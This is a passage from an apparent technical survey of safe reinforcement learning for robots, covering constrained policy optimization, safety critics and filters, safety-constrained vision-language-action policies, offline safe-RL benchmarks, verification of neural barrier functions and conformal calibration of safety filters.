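Over a full cycle the robot crashes in exactly 10% of runs, because it takes the shortcut in one round out of three. But each policy in the cycle crashes in either 30% of runs or none, and the engineer gets whichever one training stops on. A neural network policy changes more gradually, but its crash rate swings for the same reason. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the crash rate is above the limit, so it is often too high by the time the crash rate comes down. A smaller $\eta$ makes the swings gentler but corrects an unsafe policy more slowly. PID-Lagrangian methods damp the swings by also adjusting the multiplier according to the current size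 of the violation and its trend, as industrial controllers do.

Even without oscillation, the objective permits crashes. The best policy in this example takes the shortcut in a third of its episodes and crashes in one episode in ten. It earns an average reward of about 9.47, more than the 9.2 of a robot that always takes the detour. Its crash rate meets the budget of 0.1 expected crashes, and maximizing reward pushes the policy to use the whole budget. With a budget of zero, however, $\lambda$ can never fall because the average number of crashes cannot be negative, so every crash during training raises $\lambda$ permanently.

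### Limiting the cost at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues published in 2017, aims to respect the budget at every update. It looks for a new policy that earns more estimated reward, keeps the estimated cost within the budget, and stays within a distance $\delta$ of the current policy. If no such policy exists, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. When CPO solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

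$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le B + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, if the robot takes the new policy's action once and then follows the old policy.

So CPO nearly satisfies the constraint, and smaller steps bring it closer. But with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the cost may exceed the budget by 1.4, so the bound is useless for a budget of 0.1 crashes. In practice, CPO also solves each step only approximately, from sampled data. The bound helps explain why small updates work better than large ones, but it is not enough to certify that a robot is safe.

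### Avoiding harm during learning

Both algorithms learn about crashes by causing them during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Two methods from 2021 make trial runs safer by using a critic that predicts the probability of failure.

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, first trains the critic on earlier runs that include violations. While the task policy is learning, a recovery policy trained only to lower the risk takes over whenever the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky. The task policy's training data then pair the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. Because retreating earns little reward, the task policy learns to avoid risky proposals without an explicit penalty.

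"Conservative Safety Critics", by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, addresses the critic's errors early in training, when it has seen few failures. It trains the critic to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions, and the robot resamples its action until the predicted risk falls below a limit. This makes it possible to bound the probability of failure in each round of training, though not at zero.

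A reliable safety filter can play the same role during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce the achievable reward, although engineers often expect its interruptions to do so. A filter that blocks only the actions leading into the unsafe set never corrects a policy that always avoids failure, so every such policy achieves the same reward with the filter as without it. Since the filter also makes every other policy safe, the best filtered policy achieves exactly as much reward as the best safe policy.

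Any lost reward therefore comes from false refusals. For example, a filter that assumes half the wall robot's real braking power limits its speed at every distance to about 71% of what is safe, and no amount of training will recover the lost time. False acceptances don't reduce the reward, but they let unsafe actions through. The result also holds only if the filter stays on after training. A policy trained with a filter may never have learned to brake, because the filter always did it.

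### Constraints on vision-language-action policies

Most vision-language-action (VLA) policies learn by imitating demonstrations (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026), so their training doesn't explicitly address harm. SafeVLA (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety constraint afterwards by fine-tuning such a policy with PPO-Lagrangian. In its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, a simulated household robot drives to a target or fetches an object. The constraint covers hazards such as corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

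ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi, replaces the summed cost with a critic that estimates the worst future margin, using the discounted safety Bellman equation. If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update leaves out the reward and moves the policy towards actions with a higher safety value. A multiplier still sets the strength of this safety update, but it has no effect in states the critic rates as safe.

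In tasks with continuous actions, the critic's training target uses the current policy's next action, so the critic can be too strict in the same way as a critic trained on a fixed policy.

The critic also needs a margin for every camera image. An open-weight vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a few fixed questions about each frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Tayal and Nambi take a weighted sum of the answers and calibrate it against a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished policy runs without the vision-language model or the critic.

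The table shows results from 200 simulated episodes per task. The first figure is the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeded without a violation, and the second is the average cost per episode.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above (small network, not a VLA policy) | 8 / 45.7 | 22 / 2.66 | 32 / 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 30 / 22.2 | 34 / 14.6 | 54 / 6.90 |
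| Safety-CHORES, driving | 45 / 13.2 | 59 / 1.82 | 68 / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15 / 14.1 | 34 / 8.98 | 49 / 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10 / 45.0 | 34 / 13.4 | 45 / 3.50 |

Constrained training helps in all five tasks, and ShieldVLA does better than SafeVLA on both measures in each. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but averaging the per-task reductions in the table gives 47%, and summing the costs first gives 55%. Even the best policy failed or broke a rule in about a third of its episodes on the easiest task and two thirds on the hardest. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA for setting a soft limit, since training lowers the average cost but nothing enforces a boundary at run time.

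An extra test on the wheeled robot separates the effects of the two changes in ShieldVLA. With the same critic used as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the cost was 7.80, nearly half SafeVLA's, and the success rate was unchanged at 33%. Adding the switch between reward and safety raised success to 54% and lowered the cost only a little. So the critic seems to account for most of the safety gain, and the switch for the gain in success.

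The evidence for the graded margin is more mixed. Tayal and Nambi replaced it with a plain collision signal on four tasks. This reduced the wheeled robot's cost from 6.90 to 2.80 and the arm's from 3.50 to 1.20, but both robots succeeded much less often. On the fetching task, the plain signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60% but also increased the cost.

ShieldVLA also kept its lead when Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting. With both changed at once, SafeVLA's cost on the wheeled robot rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. They suggest that the critic's estimates become more cautious for unfamiliar images, which triggers recovery earlier, but the critic does not run during these tests, so it cannot be the direct cause. All five tasks are simulated, and the method needs many training runs close to the boundary of the safe set.

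### Safety gains without anticipation

In many driving simulators the cost stays at zero until impact, so a vision-language model that recognizes danger in an image might give earlier warning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. They compared each frame with captions of safe and dangerous driving. They added the safe score, weighted by a measure of confidence, to the reward as a bonus, and used the danger score, averaged over a round of training, in updating $\lambda$. The policy was a small driving network that never received the images.

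With the CLIP signals, the share of catastrophic episodes (those with more than four times the budgeted cost) fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest of three driving settings, hardly changed on the middle one, and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. Some of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from inactivity, because the share of episodes with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%.

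The danger score did not cause the improvement. In another simulator, where Tetteh and Fleming analysed the update in detail, the score tightened a budget of 25 by only about 0.001. Averaging the score over a round of training also discards the order of events, so the timing of even a perfect warning would have been lost. In any case, the CLIP scores provided no warning, since none of them rose in the 40 steps before a collision.

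A follow-up by Tetteh and Fleming (2026), *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, replaced the confidence measure with a constant. The catastrophe rate changed by only 1.6 percentage points, which is within chance. In the racing simulator, confidence dropped about 20 steps before contact, but it dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near. Negating the safe captions made hardly any difference. The score appears to measure how much the image looks like a car on a racetrack, and a car drifting off course stops looking like that before it hits anything.

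A better policy is therefore weak evidence that the safety signal detects danger. It is also unclear whether ShieldVLA's margins do, because their calibration gives every frame of an episode the same label. Calibration alone therefore could not show whether the score responds to the scene instead of the hazard.

### Practising inside a world model

*SafeDojo* (2026) learns its cost signal from recorded collisions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers collected 1,500 simulated runs of a robot arm, half of them with collisions. They used these runs to train two evaluators and a world model that predicts future camera images from actions. One evaluator estimates from the predicted images whether the robot is completing the task. The other uses the current latent and the next eight actions to predict the probability of contact at each step before the robot acts.

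The VLA policy then trains entirely in predicted video. It generates 16 action sequences from one starting image, and the update favours those with more reward and less predicted contact than the others in the group. The penalty weight on contact, $\lambda$, follows the rule given earlier, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

The researchers compared this with other ways of fine-tuning the same policy, on tasks with an obstacle near the target object. The last column follows from the first two.

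| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Completed without collision (%) | Share of completed tasks with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1 | 39.0 | 25 |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1 | 39.9 | 26 |
| World model, reward only (WMPO) | 60.6 | 44.9 | 26 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 17 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 17 |

Both constrained methods, SafeVLA and SafeDojo, reduce the share of completed tasks that involve a collision from about a quarter to a sixth. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes only from completing more tasks, as the reward-only world model also does. The lead disappeared when the researchers moved the obstacle away from the target and into the arm's path without retraining the policies, with SafeDojo completing 49.6% of tasks without a collision and SafeVLA 49.5%. On real arms, SafeDojo did best of the methods tested, completing 70% of trials safely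 across five tasks, but there were few trials.

Adapting the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training mattered less than its starting value. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, too few for $\lambda$ to change much at such a small step size. On one task, a starting value of 0.1 gave 38% safe completions, 0.2 gave 58%, and 0.6 gave 26%. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed at 0.3, instead of letting it adapt from that value, lowered safe completions only from 48% to 46%.

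The final policy had a predicted cost of 0.10, well within the budget. This cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that the evaluator predicts in imagined video. As *SafeDojo* acknowledges, staying within the budget does not show that the robot meets a limit on real collisions.

### Learning from a fixed log

When there is no simulator or good world model, the policy can be trained using only a log of past runs, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The robot does not run the policy during training, so training causes no harm, but it also cannot show where the policy's estimates are wrong.

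A network can predict the cost of actions missing from the data only by extrapolation, and an algorithm that searches for the lowest predicted cost tends to find the largest underestimate. Suppose ten unrecorded actions all have a true cost of 5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 1.9 on average. A robot that could try the action would soon correct this estimate, but in offline training the error remains and spreads to earlier states through the value update. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same search makes a safety critic underestimate hazards.

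Many recent methods avoid the search by learning only from recorded actions, using an asymmetric loss called *expectile regression*. Suppose drivers in the same situation took two actions equally often, one with a future cost of 0 and one with a future cost of 10. Ordinary regression would give the state a value of 5. Expectile regression that penalizes overestimates nine times as much as underestimates would give it a value of 1. This is close to the cost of the best recorded action, and the network doesn't have to evaluate unrecorded ones.

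Most of these methods use a benchmark called DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which has logs for 38 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. It scales the reward so that the worst episode in the log scores 0 and the best scores 1, and divides the cost by the limit, so a cost of at most 1 counts as safe. As Keswani and colleagues stress, this cost is averaged over episodes. With a limit of 10, a policy passes if 19 episodes have zero cost and the twentieth has a cost of 200.

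Early methods applied the Lagrangian approach to logs or tried to predict good behaviour directly. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to an algorithm that stays close to recorded actions. CPQ assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns to continue a recorded run given a desired total reward and cost, so at run time an operator can request a high reward at a low cost. But the log may contain no run like that, or only a reckless one that happened to end well. In tests by Wang and Zhang, the average cost on the MetaDrive tasks was 4.37 times the limit for BCQ-Lagrangian and 1.18 times for CDT. CPQ's average cost was only 12% of the limit, but its average reward was below that of the worst recorded run.

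### Separating what is safe from what is best

Three methods from 2026 first learn from the log which states and actions are safe, ignoring reward, and then maximize reward within those limits, so they don't need the penalty weight $\lambda$.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, keep the idea of a budget but treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Their method, BCRL, learns the lowest expected future cost $Q_C(s,u)$ that is possible after each action $u$, and permits the action only if this does not exceed the remaining budget $b$. If outcomes are certain, the budget simply shrinks by each cost as it occurs. With random outcomes this can leave the robot with no permitted action, so BCRL updates the budget differently. Ignoring discounting, the rule is

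$$b' = V_C(s') + b - Q_C(s,u),$$

where $V_C(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the state $s'$ that the robot actually reaches.

For example, suppose the budget is 3 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 0 or one where it is 4. The action itself costs nothing, so $Q_C$ is 2 and there is 1 unit to spare. With exact accounting, a robot that reached the bad state would need 4 but have only 3. BCRL instead gives it $4 + 1 = 5$ in the bad state and $0 + 1 = 1$ in the good one, which averages to 3. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that follows this rule meets the original limit on expected cost, provided the cost functions are exact. Because a robot that reaches a bad state receives a larger budget, a single run can still exceed that limit.

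Wang and Zhang aim for no violations. Their method, MoViL, uses the chain of yes-or-no classifiers described in the previous section, with labels from the log. A state stays in the estimated safe set if at least 10% of what followed it in the log was safe. The theorem behind the method assumes that outcomes are certain, in which case the 10% means that some recorded action was safe. If outcomes are random, the 10% could be luck. The policy imitates the highest-reward fifth of the low-cost runs. At run time, a second classifier checks each proposed action, and if the action fails, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted cost among ten similar actions. Without this check, the imitation policy earned more reward but came close to the cost limit.

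FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, trains a network that turns a random code into an action. On recorded steps that a safety critic rates as safe, the update raises the predicted reward, and on unsafe ones it lowers the predicted hazard. In both cases, a penalty keeps the action close to the recorded one. At run time, FOCAL also generates several candidate actions and discards those the critic rates as unsafe. Near the edge of the estimated safe set, it draws the random codes from a narrower range, which produces more typical actions.

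The critic also weights a violation 25 times as heavily as a safe state, which offsets some of the short-sightedness that discounting causes.

The table gives average reward and cost on the two groups of tasks that all three papers cover, along with CDT's results from the same paper.

| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | CDT there | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | CDT there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
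| MoViL | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 1.41 | 0.58 / 0.03 | 0.44 / 1.18 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 1.45 |

All three methods keep these averages within the limit. MoViL also met the limit on each of its 17 tasks, with costs of at most 11% of what was allowed, and FOCAL met it on each of its 26. The rows are not directly comparable, because the papers set different limits. Wang and Zhang allowed a cost of 10, Keswani and colleagues allowed 5 on these tasks, and Brahmanage and Kumar averaged over three limits. This is probably one reason CDT looks twice as dangerous in the last row as in the first. Within each paper, the comparison favours learning the safe set separately, though CDT often earns more reward where it breaks the limit.

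Cost can vary widely between runs even when the average is below 1. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on records of real ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, where a policy could not be allowed to learn by trial and error. Ships controlled by BCRL completed 88% of their voyages, compared with 73% for the best competing method. Their rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, slightly lower than the recorded ships' rate of 0.30. One competing method had a rate of 0.11, but its ships never completed a voyage and averaged 21 m/s, nearly five times the recorded speed.

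## Checking a learned barrier or value function

A network can reach zero training loss and still be wrong, because the loss measures errors only at the training states. Suppose the wall robot needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a network learns its barrier from samples 0.1 m apart. At that speed, the network outputs −0.2 at 0.8 m from the wall and −0.1 at 0.9 m, both with the correct sign, but +0.05 at 0.85 m. The training loss is zero, but the network rates 0.85 m as safe when the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

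Theorems about learned functions often assume that the functions are accurate even at states outside the data. For example, Wang and Zhang's guarantee for their chain of classifiers holds only if each network's error stays within fixed limits at every state in the current set. The Lipschitz theorem of Robey and colleagues covers the states between samples, but it requires too many samples to be practical for most robots.

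If engineers know the equations of motion, they can try to prove that the trained function is correct throughout a region. Otherwise they can test it on new examples and derive a statistical bound on its error rate.

### Searching for counterexamples

To check a barrier $h$ in a region, a solver searches the states there with $h \ge 0$ for one that is a failure state or where no allowed action satisfies the barrier inequality. The barrier is valid in the region if the solver proves that no such state exists. Any such state it finds is a *counterexample*, which shows where the network needs more training.

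Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, build this into a loop:

1. Train the barrier on states drawn evenly from the state space.
2. Have the solver search for a counterexample.
3. If it finds one, add it to the training data and go back to step 1. If it proves that none exists, stop.

In the wall example, the solver might return the state at 0.85 m and 2 m/s, and retraining would then push the network's output there below zero. This can raise the output somewhere else, so the loop may need many rounds and isn't guaranteed to end. The critic that Liu, Liu and Dolan use also searches for bad states during training, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

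General-purpose solvers such as dReal can handle sines and exponentials in the equations of motion. If dReal determines that no counterexample exists, the condition is proved. A counterexample it reports may be a false alarm, because the state is only guaranteed to break the condition to within a chosen numerical tolerance. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit of such solvers at about three state variables or a small network.

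### Exact checks for ReLU networks

Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs) allow a faster check. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so $h$ is a linear function $w\cdot x + b$ wherever the same units have positive inputs. This divides the state space into flat-sided pieces. The checker only needs to examine the pieces that contain part of the boundary $h = 0$, because the robot cannot leave the kept set without crossing it. In each of these pieces, the checker must show that the robot can always move along the boundary or inwards, which means $w\cdot\dot x \ge 0$.

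Where pieces meet, $h$ has a crease and no single slope. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) handles creases by checking the combinations of pieces that meet there, and $n$ pieces can have up to $2^n - 1$ combinations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each piece separately is enough for a robot with a fixed policy. If ten pieces meet, this takes at most ten checks instead of up to 1,023.

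The algorithm starts with one point inside the kept set and one outside, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a piece on the boundary. It then moves through neighbouring pieces until it has listed every piece that the boundary crosses, which works if the boundary is connected. In each piece, an optimizer looks for a boundary state where the robot moves outwards. If it finds one, the barrier is invalid. If it finds none in any piece, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

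This settled whether each of the 24 barriers in the tests, which had between two and six state variables, was valid, and several were not. The 2023 method did so for only five. The running time still grows steeply. A barrier with six state variables and two layers of 12 neurons took about 8,000 times as long as one with two state variables and a single layer of 32.

Zhang and colleagues train the network to be easier to check. They penalize differences between the on-off patterns of similar boundary states, so that the boundary passes through fewer pieces. Their checker also tries quick, conservative tests before the exact ones.

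### Bounding a whole region at once

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) give up exactness for speed in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. Their method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. It encloses every curved function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network.

If the input $y$ of a ReLU ranges from −1 to 3 over a small region of the state space, its output lies between 0 and the line $0.75y + 0.75$, which joins the two ends of the curve. The next layer computes weighted sums of such outputs. To get a lower bound on a sum, the method uses the lower line for positive weights and the upper line for negative ones. After the last layer, it has one linear function of the state that stays below $h$ throughout the region and another that stays above.

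The barrier condition also contains the gradient of $h$. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and each factor combines the layer's weights with the slopes of its activation functions. The method bounds these slopes by straight lines too and multiplies the factors, starting from the output. The product of two varying quantities $a$ and $b$ is not linear, however, so each multiplication needs a further step called a McCormick relaxation. If $a$ is at least $a_0$ and $b$ is at least $b_0$, then $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$ cannot be negative, and so

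$$ab \ \ge\ a_0 b + b_0 a - a_0 b_0.$$

The right-hand side is linear. If $a$ ranges from 1 to 2 and $b$ from 3 to 5, the bound is exact at $a = 1$, but at $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ it gives 8, while the product $ab$ is 10. The same step multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, and the method replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and a bound on its error.

The result is a linear lower bound on the barrier expression $\dot h + kh$ under the best allowed action. The regions are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and their equivalents in higher dimensions. A linear function is lowest at a corner of such a shape, so checking the corners is enough. A region outside the failure set passes if the lower bound is nowhere negative, or if $h$ is negative throughout. A region of failure states passes only if $h$ is negative throughout. If the bounds prove that some state breaks a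 condition, the barrier is invalid. If they are too loose to decide, the method splits the region in two across its longest edge and checks both parts. A graphics card can process many regions at once.

Vertovec and colleagues proved barriers valid for six systems with two to four state variables. dReal finished on two of them, taking 635 and 1,820 seconds, while their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. Their method took 145 seconds to check a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Its longest run took 36 minutes and about three million regions, although the network had only two layers of 64 neurons. That run was evidently the cart-pole, which has four state variables, so the number of state variables seems to be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Halving a region along every axis gives 16 parts with four state variables, but 16,384 parts for a seven-joint arm, which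 has fourteen.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) checks a robot with a neural network controller over several time steps. It can split either the range of a state variable or the input range of a neuron, and it chooses by using the gradient of the bound to estimate which split will tighten the bound most.

### What a proof assumes

The most important assumption in these proofs is that the equations of motion are correct. The function $h = d - v^2/4$ is provably valid for a robot approaching a wall that can brake at 2 m/s², but the proof no longer holds if a wet floor halves the braking. The method of Vertovec and colleagues also accepts dynamics in the form of a neural network, but the proof then applies to the learned model, not to the machine.

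The failure set also has to be correct, which is uncertain if a network inferred it from demonstrations. The controller has to know the robot's true state. And the checked region has to contain the whole set the robot is meant to stay in, since the proof doesn't cover a robot that leaves the region.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first assumption for drones that carry payloads or fly in wind. During the flight, a network learns the difference between the motion predicted by the equations and the observed motion. A statistical method bounds the remaining error, and the filter picks actions that satisfy the barrier condition for every error within this bound. In a test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. But the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability, and it requires the dynamics and the trajectory to be sufficiently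 smooth.

### Conformal calibration

A filter that works from camera images usually has no equations to prove anything about, but *conformal calibration* needs only examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses it for a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. A network gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter rejects the action if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or the braking that follows.

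To keep the chance of accepting a dangerous action below a level $\delta$, the designer takes three steps:

1. Collect $n$ dangerous actions that played no part in training the network.
2. Compute their danger scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Set $\tau$ to the score at position $r = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

This works because, if a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the $n$ old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below $\tau$, which puts it in one of the lowest $r$ places. The chance of that is at most $r/(n+1)$, which is at most $\delta$.

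Mootz and colleagues had 598 dangerous examples, each from a different episode, and chose $\delta = 0.02$. Since $0.02 \times 599 = 11.98$, which is rounded down, the threshold was the 11th smallest score. The position $r$ must be at least 1, so a level of 2% requires at least 49 examples and a level of 0.1% requires at least 999. With exactly 49 examples at the 2% level, the threshold is the smallest score.

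The guarantee covers the chance of accepting one new dangerous action, drawn in the same way as the calibration examples and averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The rate for a particular set can be higher than this average. With 49 examples, about one set in twelve gives a threshold that accepts more than 5% of dangerous actions. With 598, this practically never happens, although the true rate is still slightly above 2% for about a third of the sets.

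The guarantee also averages over different kinds of danger. One filter that Mootz and colleagues tested used an encoding that had lost the block's position. As intended, it accepted only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but it accepted 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block.

False refusals have no bound, so even a filter with random scores would meet the 2% level by refusing about 98% of all actions, safe or not. A better score reduces false refusals, and a stricter level increases them. The least cautious of the three camera-based filters refused 16% of safe actions at a level of 2%, and 28% at 0.2%.

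### From one decision to a whole run

An episode in the maze lasts up to 60 actions, but the guarantee applies to only one action at a time. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances of each error (the *union bound*). For 60 decisions at 2% each, this sum is 120%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. If every proposed action were dangerous and the errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 70%.

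The true figure is usually much lower, because most proposed actions are safe. In 150 test episodes, 48% ended in a contact without a filter and 7% with the filter that refused the fewest safe actions. But 7% is more than three times the 2% level, and it could not be predicted from the calibration. A designer could get a 2% bound for the whole episode by setting the level for each decision to 0.033%, but this would take at least 2,999 dangerous examples and make the filter refuse more safe actions. The union bound would also require every decision to resemble the calibration data, but Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions instead of the planner's.

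The remedy is to calibrate on whole trajectories. Each example is then a complete run with the policy and filter in place, and its score is the lowest margin that the robot reached. Suppose $m$ of $N$ independent runs end in failure. The designer looks for a failure rate $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \ \le\ \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer failures if the true rate were $\epsilon$. If this chance is at most $\beta$, the true rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$. For example, after 300 runs without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most about 1% of runs. This confidence applies to the test the designer actually ran, rather than to an average over possible tests, which could hide an unlucky sample. The bound doesn't depend on how long a run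 takes or how many decisions the robot makes, as long as the runs in use are no longer than those in the test.

### Shrinking a safe set until it passes

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this bound to correct safety value functions learned with DeepReach. The candidate safe set contains every state where the learned value is at least a buffer $c$. They draw random states from this set, simulate the learned backup policy from each, and compute $\epsilon$ from the number of failures. If $\epsilon$ is too high, they shrink the set by raising $c$ and test again. They prove that conformal calibration and *scenario optimization*, an older method from control engineering, give the same bound here.

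With $\beta$ set to $10^{-16}$, a designer can try thousands of buffers with practically no risk of passing a bad one by luck. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 at this confidence takes about 368,000 simulated runs if none fail, and more if some do.

An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no failures in the test, so a few bad states could enlarge the buffer and exclude large safe areas. Lin and Bansal compared the two versions on a simulation with nine state variables, in which three vehicles must avoid each other. Lowering the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% made the certified set 45% larger.

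A higher buffer shrinks the set everywhere, even if the network is wrong in only one region. Lin and Bansal therefore also retrain the network on the lowest margins reached in simulation, giving much less weight to errors that are too cautious. At a certified safety of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the set by only 2.3% for the three vehicles and by 9.6% for a rocket landing with six state variables. It mattered most when the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, because no buffer passed the test before retraining and a set of useful size passed afterwards.

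The certified rate is an average over starting states drawn at random from the set. If the failures are concentrated in one part of the set and the robot often starts there, it will fail more often than the certified rate implies. The simulations also had a fixed time limit and did not include worst-case disturbances.

### Checking only where the robot's guesses are reliable

A filter that guards against everything a person might do can leave a robot unable to move. A *belief-space* safety filter assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the person and updates these probabilities, called *beliefs*, from new observations. It ignores actions that are possible only under unlikely hypotheses. The safety value function then depends on the beliefs as well as the physical state.

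*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets someone crossing the road. Whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and which of nine points they are heading for, is hidden from the car. Including the car's beliefs about these, the problem has 18 state variables. The simulated person follows a policy trained to cause failures, and learns to move in ways that keep the car's beliefs uncertain. In 1,000 trials, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it finish its task in 99.8%. A filter without beliefs kept it safe in 77.7% and let it finish in 37.6%.

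The filter is weakest when a person does something it has already ruled out. Hu first tested the filter in the same way as Lin and Bansal, with 20,000 runs. The test produced 438 failures, which certifies a safety level of 97.34%. In more than three quarters of these failures, the person had acted outside the car's predicted range. Raising the buffer would increase the certified safety level, but it would also make the car reject many situations in which its beliefs were fine.

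Hu instead trains a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the beliefs will stay reliable throughout the run. The car uses the filter only from starting states the classifier approves, and the test draws its runs only from those states. This time there were 107 failures in 20,000 runs, which certifies 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting states. In those cases the car has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter, and the certificate does not cover what happens next.

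Even after this selection, wrong expectations about the person were involved in 101 of the 107 failures. A better classifier, or better predictions of what people do, could raise the certified safety without changing the value function. The certified figure also applies only to the one simulated opponent and to ten-second runs. Hu expects ordinary pedestrians to cause fewer failures than an opponent trained to cause them. This is plausible, but the theorem does not cover ordinary pedestrians.

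## Safety filters that work from camera images

A *latent safety filter* works from camera images, so it can be used when a robot's surroundings are hard to measure or model. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has no sensor for each sweet's position, and the way the sweets slide is hard to describe with equations, but its camera images show whether any have spilled. The filter uses a world model, a network that encodes images into a latent state and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. The filter's failure set, safety value function and backup policy are all defined in terms of this latent state.

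### Reachability inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy describe the basic method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It has four steps:

1. Record runs of mixed quality, including failures, and train a world model on them. Its encoder turns each observation into a latent $z$, and its transition network predicts the next latent $z'$ from $z$ and an action $u$.
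2. Label the recorded images as failed or not, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative on failures and positive elsewhere. This classifier is the margin function.
3. Solve the discounted safety Bellman equation by reinforcement learning, with predicted latents in place of real states.
4. At run time, predict the latent that would follow the proposed action, and switch to the backup policy if its value is at or below a small threshold.

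The robot doesn't move during step 3, so learning the filter causes no further spills. If the world model makes random predictions, the method averages over them. The average can hide a rare accident, as in the wet-floor example. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several predictions instead.

The person who labels the images only has to recognize harm that has already happened. The value function is then used to identify when that harm became unavoidable. In one simulated run, an arm pushed two blocks until they toppled. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

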